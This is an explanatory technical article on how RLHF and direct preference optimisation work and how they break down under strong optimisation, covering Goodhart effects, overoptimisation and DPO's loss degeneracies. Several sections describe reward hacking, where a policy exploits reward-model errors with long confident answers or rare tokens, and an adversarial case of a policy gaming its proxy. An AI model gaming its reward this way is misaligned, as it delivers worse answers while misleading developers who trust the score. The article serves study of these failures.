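# How RLHF and direct preference optimisation break down under strong optimisation

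## How RLHF and DPO train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use them after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection drawn mostly from the web. A pretrained model can be relied on only to continue text. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which the model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers first correct this by training the model on questions paired with good answers. RLHF and DPO usually come next. People compare answers to the same question and mark the ones they prefer, and training shifts the model towards answers like those.

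Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so training raises a score fitted to a limited sample of human choices. The score matches people's preferences fairly often on answers like the ones they compared, but it is wrong in some cases that nobody has identified. Training favours whatever scores highly, so strong enough optimisation exploits these errors as well as making real improvements. Answers improve with the score up to some point, after which the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

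### The InstructGPT recipe

The standard form of RLHF comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3, its 2020 pretrained model, to produce a family of models called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied the human judgements. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. The method has three steps.

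**Supervised fine-tuning.** The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some their own and others from users of OpenAI's interface for developers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. All later training starts from the resulting model, which also serves as the reference model, a fixed point for measuring later drift.

**Reward modelling.** The contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, one preferred and one rejected), so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model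 even for their largest language model, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

**Reinforcement learning.** The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. PPO compares each score with one predicted by another network, the critic, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. The critic takes extra memory and computation, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer algorithms that do without it.

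Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The InstructGPT models scored worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks, but the researchers reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

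Several details of the same work bear on how well the reward model represented human preferences. The training labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so there was no single set of preferences for it to learn. When the researchers split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 70%. Most of the comparisons were between responses from the supervised models, but the last step uses the reward model to score a policy whose responses grow steadily less like theirs. The labels also did not quite measure what the researchers wanted. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, and told labellers to put those first in the final evaluations.

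The method still worked, but the standard recipe has included a guard against overoptimisation from the start. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the supervised model, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

### Turning choices into a score

To train a reward model on choices, one needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Write *x* for the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two responses, and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of a response. The probability that a person prefers *y*₁ is then

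$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them. The derivation of DPO relies heavily on this property.

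Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. With *y*_w for the preferred response and *y*_l for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \, \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the symbol E stands for an average, here over the preference pairs. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the sum behind this average, and a pair that it orders wrongly by two points adds 2.13. So training spends most of its effort on the pairs that the reward model still gets wrong.

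The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one underlying score and that, apart from random noise, people's choices depend only on these scores. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real choices violate this assumption. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because they judge each pair on a different quality. Different annotators also want different things. A single number per response cannot represent either pattern, so some of a reward model's error would remain however much data was added.

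### The objective and its exact solution

The drift penalty needs a measure of drift, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the policy gives to response *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

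The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the policy keeps responses that account for half of the reference model's probability, in the same proportions, and drops the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it keeps only a thousandth, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the divergence grows large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write.

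RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

that is, expected reward minus beta times KL, averaged over prompts. Beta is a number that the developer chooses. A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it go further in pursuit of reward. The DPO paper, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

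This objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few steps to find. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one average of *r* − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. That expression equals the logarithm of π divided by π_ref · exp(*r*/β). The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one over all responses. Call its sum *Z*(*x*) and divide by it. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the policy and

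$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

minus log *Z*(*x*), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π\* itself: the reference distribution, with every response reweighted by exp(reward/beta).

A made-up example shows the effect of beta. Suppose the reference model writes an odd response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above the others, which tie. With beta at 1, the best policy writes the odd response about 3 times in 10,000, too rarely for anyone to notice. With beta at 0.1, the same error multiplies the response's weight relative to the others by *e*¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, and the best policy writes it 69% of the time. Both policies are correct solutions to the optimisation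 problem as posed.

In practice nobody can compute π\* directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF uses PPO to approach π\* by trial and error, while DPO avoids the need to compute *Z*(*x*).

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues read the exact solution backwards. The formula for π\* says which policy is best for a given reward. Take logarithms on both sides, rearrange, and it gives the reward for which a given policy is best:

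$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward *Z*(*x*) is still there, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. In a preference pair both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the identical term β log *Z*(*x*). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. What remains is a probability of human preference written entirely in terms of two language models:

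$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The final step puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π\* and fits it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \, \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

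This is the earlier reward-model loss with one substitution. The implicit reward, r̂ in the formula, replaces the reward model's score. It is beta times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. DPO therefore still fits a reward to human choices, which is what the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, literally means. The substitution loses no generality in principle, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent here if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

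The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does to a pair:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\, \Big( \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front sets the strength of this push. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is one half for every pair. The factor approaches one when the implicit reward of the rejected response is far above that of the preferred response, and shrinks towards zero when it is far below. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model could degenerate.

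Beta again determines how far the policy must move from the reference model. To predict an 88% preference for one response over another, their implicit rewards must differ by 2. With beta at 1, the policy must shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of *e*², about 7, relative to the reference model; with beta at 0.1, the factor is *e*²⁰, nearly 500 million.

It is less clear how closely beta keeps the policy to the reference model during training. Lambert describes DPO as stepping towards the exact solution for the chosen beta, so that the KL divergence is fixed in advance. Raheja and Pochhi object that the constraint applies only at that solution and not during training, which they think is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Both descriptions can be right, because a real run stops after some number of passes over a finite set of pairs, and the resulting policy depends on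 the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on beta.

Unlike RLHF, DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the policy never writes a response during training. This makes DPO far simpler to run, and the early results were good. Rafailov and colleagues compared 22 training runs on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with a classifier supplying the true reward. DPO reached more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. All the models had 6 billion parameters or fewer.

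### Where developers use them now

Preference training has since become one stage in a longer process. Lambert, in the edition of November 2026, divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference training by RLHF or related methods, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. These stages can overlap. The last stage for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish full details of their training.

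Developers have used DPO and its variants to train Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and many other open-weight models. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better in comparisons, but that developers still use DPO extensively because it is simple and the data usually matter more than the algorithm. The preference data no longer have to come from humans. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the preferred responses came from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Such data are a less direct proxy for what people want than human judgements are, because they rest on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer.

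### Best-of-n, and how to apply more pressure

There is also a way to optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-*n*, one draws *n* responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers use it as a baseline for RLHF, and Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Although the model stays the same, the responses that reach the user follow a new distribution, and one can ask how far this has moved from the old one. The usual answer is

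$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 0.6 nats for *n* = 4, about 6 for *n* = 1,000 and about 10 for *n* = 60,000. A small amount of drift takes few samples this way, but each further nat takes nearly three times as many.

The formula gives an upper limit rather than an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved the equality with a model that has only two outputs, both equally likely. However large *n* gets, selection can at most produce the better output every time, which moves the model by log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound. They also showed that the formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the *n*. This is normally true of long free-form answers but not of short answers to multiple-choice questions.

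A developer can push harder on the proxy reward, the score that the optimisation raises, by training for more steps or lowering beta in PPO or DPO, or by raising *n* in best-of-*n*. Changing the number of steps can even have much the same effect as changing beta. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps when they applied no KL penalty. In their setting, adding a penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

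Much of the literature treats KL divergence as a limited resource that optimisation uses up. It is a good measure of optimisation pressure within one method, but it is misleading for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. A policy can also drift in ways that have nothing to do with reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

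### Goodhart's law, overoptimisation and reward hacking

The general principle behind this problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Gao and colleagues quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score tracked quality among responses that nobody had selected for their score. Selecting for the score changes which responses turn up and favours those that the reward model overrates.

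Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, such as an answer key or a larger reward model that stands in for the human judges. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy by exploiting its errors instead of doing what was wanted. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a reward model happens to score highly.

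Many papers use "overoptimisation" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives reward hacking and Goodhart's law as other names for overoptimisation, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) writes "overoptimization (or reward hacking)" for a range in which performance may only level off. The terms are worth distinguishing because they require different evidence. Overoptimisation is a relationship between the proxy and gold reward curves, so showing it requires measuring the gold reward at several strengths of optimisation. Reward hacking is a behaviour that can be found in a single response, and it can occur while the average gold reward is still rising.

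Both differ from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can get just as high a proxy reward on prompts it has never seen, even though its answers are worse.

These definitions all fit RLHF easily, because it has a separate reward model whose rising score can be compared with people's judgements of the answers. DPO has no such model, and its policy generates no responses during training through which it could find errors in one. But DPO's implicit reward rests on the same kind of finite, noisy choices. Rafailov and colleagues asked how overoptimisation would appear in DPO, and whether the slight decline in win rate during training in their dialogue experiment was already an instance of it. They left both questions open, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*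 (2024) later took up the first.

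## What the mathematics predicts under strong optimisation

The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results to sum to 1. As beta gets smaller, true reward can first rise and then fall, even when a prompt has only three possible responses. Suppose these are an ordinary answer, a better one, and a confident but wrong one, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so its scores are correct for 99% of the reference model's responses.

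| Beta | Probability of ordinary, better and wrong answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (reference model) | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.004, 0.057, 0.939 | 1.94 | −0.88 | 4.22 |

As beta falls, the better answer at first gains more probability than the wrong one, and both true and proxy reward rise. True reward peaks when beta is about 0.82. When beta is 0.5, the policy is worse than the reference model, although its proxy reward is more than seven times as high. When beta is 0.2, the policy gives the wrong answer 94% of the time.

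The true reward also depends on the method of optimisation. Best-of-*n* with ten samples moves the distribution about as far as beta at 0.5 does (0.90 nats), but its true reward is 0.46 instead of 0.06. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, whereas exponential reweighting also gives the wrong answer more weight the further its score is ahead. Best-of-*n* still fails under stronger optimisation, and with a hundred samples its true reward falls to −0.27.

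### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues later applied them to reward models.

The regressional effect arises because a proxy is partly noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will on average be less outstanding as players than as tall people. To put this into a formula, let *X* be the true reward of a response and *Z* the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is *X* + *Z*. If *X* and *Z* are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward *s* is

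$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

If the error has half the variance of the true reward, the fraction is two thirds. A response that scores three points above average then has, on average, a true reward two points above average, and the remaining point is error.

This formula cannot produce a decline in expected true reward. Variances are positive, so the fraction lies between zero and one, and expected true reward rises linearly with proxy reward. The proxy exaggerates every gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for errors that are not normal but stay within a narrow range. The gold rewards they had measured fell, however, so they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another Goodhart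 effect was involved.

*Embedded Agency* says the regressional effect seems the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for each score. In this simple model, the discount shrinks every score's difference from the average by the same factor, so it corrects the forecast without changing which response ranks highest.

In the extremal effect, optimisation leads to responses outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better among the responses people compared, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. They report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. They expected extremal effects to explain most of the declines they measured. They also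 note that this resembles a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that omits some relevant features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited loss.

Length can also illustrate the causal effect. Perhaps informative answers tend to be both long and good, but length itself adds nothing. A policy that optimises for length would then produce longer answers that are no better. In an experiment, this would look much like the regressional effect, with the proxy reward rising more than the true reward, so Gao and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

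The adversarial effect requires an agent that games the proxy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it in terms of adversaries who try to game the chosen measure, and in RLHF the adversary would be the policy itself. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged that their GPT-3 series models were too weak to game the proxy, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models could.

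### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

The regressional formula assumes a normal distribution, under which very large errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty protects the true reward when such errors are more common. The results depend on whether a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value *s* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *s*. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not.

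Suppose that the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed. Then for any target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold *t* and raise the total probability of responses scoring above *t* to *c*/*t*, where *c* is the gain one wants. Each of these responses scores more than *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the average. The cost is roughly

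$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}\ \text{nats}.$$

Suppose a policy raises the mean reward by 10, and the probability that a response from the reference model scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, a heavy tail. With *t* at 1,000, the policy produces an extreme response once in a hundred times, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.16 nats. With *t* at a million, it does so once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally writes a response with an enormous score. If the tail were exponential instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

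Kwa and colleagues also prove that when a quantity is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence limits how far its average can rise, and that the maximum rise shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. But if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

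The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the RLHF objective has no optimal policy, because *Z*(*x*), the average of exp(reward/beta) under the reference model, is infinite at every beta. The outcome therefore depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true quality might grow as well. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence near a fixed target, as some early RLHF work did. The most efficient way to raise the average score would then be to make the rare extreme responses more extreme, and they expect quality to end up near the reference model's level.

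A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no extra incentive to avoid huge losses.

Light-tailed error is much less dangerous if it is independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward of the optimal policy then grows without limit as beta approaches zero, provided that true reward has no upper limit. Where the exact solution exists, the reason is that the weight exp((*X* + *Z*)/β) is the product of exp(*X*/β) and exp(*Z*/β), so if *X* and *Z* are independent under the reference model, they remain independent under the optimal policy. *X* therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised true reward at the same beta, and the error adds KL divergence without lowering true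 reward.

The same division between heavy and light tails appears when one keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, which resembles best-of-*n*. If the error is independent of true reward and has a much heavier tail, the selected responses are on average no better than unselected ones, because an extremely high proxy reward most likely comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected quality of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which overoptimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

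### Errors that depend on quality

Independent error can make selection useless, but it can never make the selected responses worse than average. If the error has the same distribution for every response, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass a proxy threshold. The true reward of −0.88 in the three-response example therefore requires errors that are related to quality, and in that example the error is zero for the first two answers and three points for the worst one.

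Measurements of real reward models suggest that dependence is also the more likely explanation of observed declines. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The team then used a search method from jailbreak research to find token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about two points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward and add 13 nats of KL divergence, which is far less reward per nat than the heavy-tailed theorem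 allows.

If the error were light-tailed and independent, stronger optimisation would have kept helping, but Gao and colleagues measured declines. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a lack of independence, because policies optimised towards high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

One of their examples shows that the dependence need not be obvious. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers exactly right unless they are middling, meaning within one standard deviation of the average. To the scores of middling answers it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and all the tails are light. Average quality is 0.74 among responses with a proxy reward above 1, but only 0.34 among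 those above 3. Only about one response in 740 deserves a score above 3, while one middling answer in 14 receives such a score through error, so nearly all the top scorers are middling. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches zero as selection becomes stricter. The limit is in fact 1, the upper edge of the middling band, but their point still holds, because average quality would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

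Their evidence for dependence is indirect. They measured the tails of the total score and inferred those of the error, and they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. They concede that a better search might find heavy tails in these reward models, and that OpenAI's reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They also do not explain why completions with large errors should tend to be bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory with a formalisation that does not assume independence.

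### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but its loss has weaknesses of its own. They are easier to see in a compact notation. For one preference pair, let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

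The loss depends on the policy only through Δ, which compares two recorded responses. If the probabilities of both fall by the same factor, the loss does not change, and the lost probability must go to other responses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a minimal example with three responses, in which one person preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, another preferred *y*₂ to *y*₁, and nobody judged *y*₃. If the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, the loss is lowest whenever *y*₁ and *y*₂ are equally likely, whatever the probability of *y*₃. The minimisers include the reference model itself and the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999). The policy (0, 0, 1) is a minimiser only as a limit, since the ratio of two zero probabilities is undefined. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0 nats for the reference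 model itself, 0.41 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.10 at the limit.

In RLHF, a reward model trained on the same data would have no more information about *y*₃ and might overrate it. But if it scored the three responses equally, the explicit KL penalty would make the reference model the only optimum, whereas DPO has no such term to break the tie.

Apart from contradictory labels, the problem also arises because a language model can give far more responses to a prompt than any dataset contains. Fitting DPO is therefore like solving a system with many more unknowns than equations. To see where the probability goes, the same researchers trained a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. Their data contained a single preference between two sequences. As is usual, they first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence. They then applied DPO and two related methods,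 IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and lowered the probability of the sequences in it.

### When one response always wins

A second weakness appears when the data contain no disagreement. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a response that wins every comparison with another. The Bradley-Terry model gives a win probability of 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. Dividing an infinite difference by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the regularisation. The loss, −log σ(βΔ), keeps falling as Δ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite Δ.

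Unanimous preference data are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three annotators have a 51% chance of all choosing it, and a single annotator always produces a unanimous record. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also point out that a response that never wins ends up with zero probability, and in a small dataset many responses appear only once or twice.

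RLHF fits its reward model to the same choices with the same loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because reward models underfit. Regularisation and limited training keep the reward scores finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

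Their diagnosis is that both methods maximise the log-odds of winning, a quantity without an upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds one unit, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win probability itself, which can never exceed 1. For recorded preference pairs this leads to the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

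IPO training aims for a fixed shift, and overshooting it raises the loss. The target for Δ is 0.5 when beta is 1 and 5 when beta is 0.1, and a Δ of 5 changes the odds by a factor of about 150. In the simplest case, two responses start out equally likely and one is always preferred. The best IPO policy then gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at beta 1 and 99.3% at beta 0.1, while DPO's solution gives it 100% at both. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference numerically with three responses in a strict order of preference, running 18,000 optimisation steps at each of several values of beta. DPO put all the probability on the top response every time, whereas strong regularisation kept IPO near the reference policy. These experiments had no prompts and no language model, so they illustrate the algebra but provide little evidence about the size of the effect in real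 training.

IPO removes the unlimited push but does not make the solution unique. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses but not how far each drifts from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point in their appendix: if the data never include a third response, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. This fits the recurrent-network experiment, in which IPO also moved probability to unseen sequences.

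### When DPO and RLHF agree

The derivation of DPO from the RLHF objective suggests that the two methods have the same solution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only under a condition on the reference model. They start from a consequence of the exact solution. If the true reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by Δ*r*, the optimal RLHF policy π\* satisfies

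$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Their condition requires the right-hand side to be positive for every pair. With a reward difference of 1 and beta at 0.1, a pair fails this condition only if the reference model makes the rejected response at least *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the preferred one. This can easily happen when the preferred response is long and the rejected one is short. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so the longer response's can be more than 10 nats lower.

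When the condition fails, even the optimal RLHF policy makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. A DPO policy can likewise improve on the reference model, and so lower its loss, while still ranking the pair incorrectly. Yang and colleagues call the set of such policies the undesirable solution space. They add that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy approaches the correct ranking. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats and beta is 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely, which slows training but does not stop it.

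*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already found a related condition for IPO. IPO trains the policy to increase the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by exactly 1/(2β) compared with the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a policy with zero loss still gives that response more probability.

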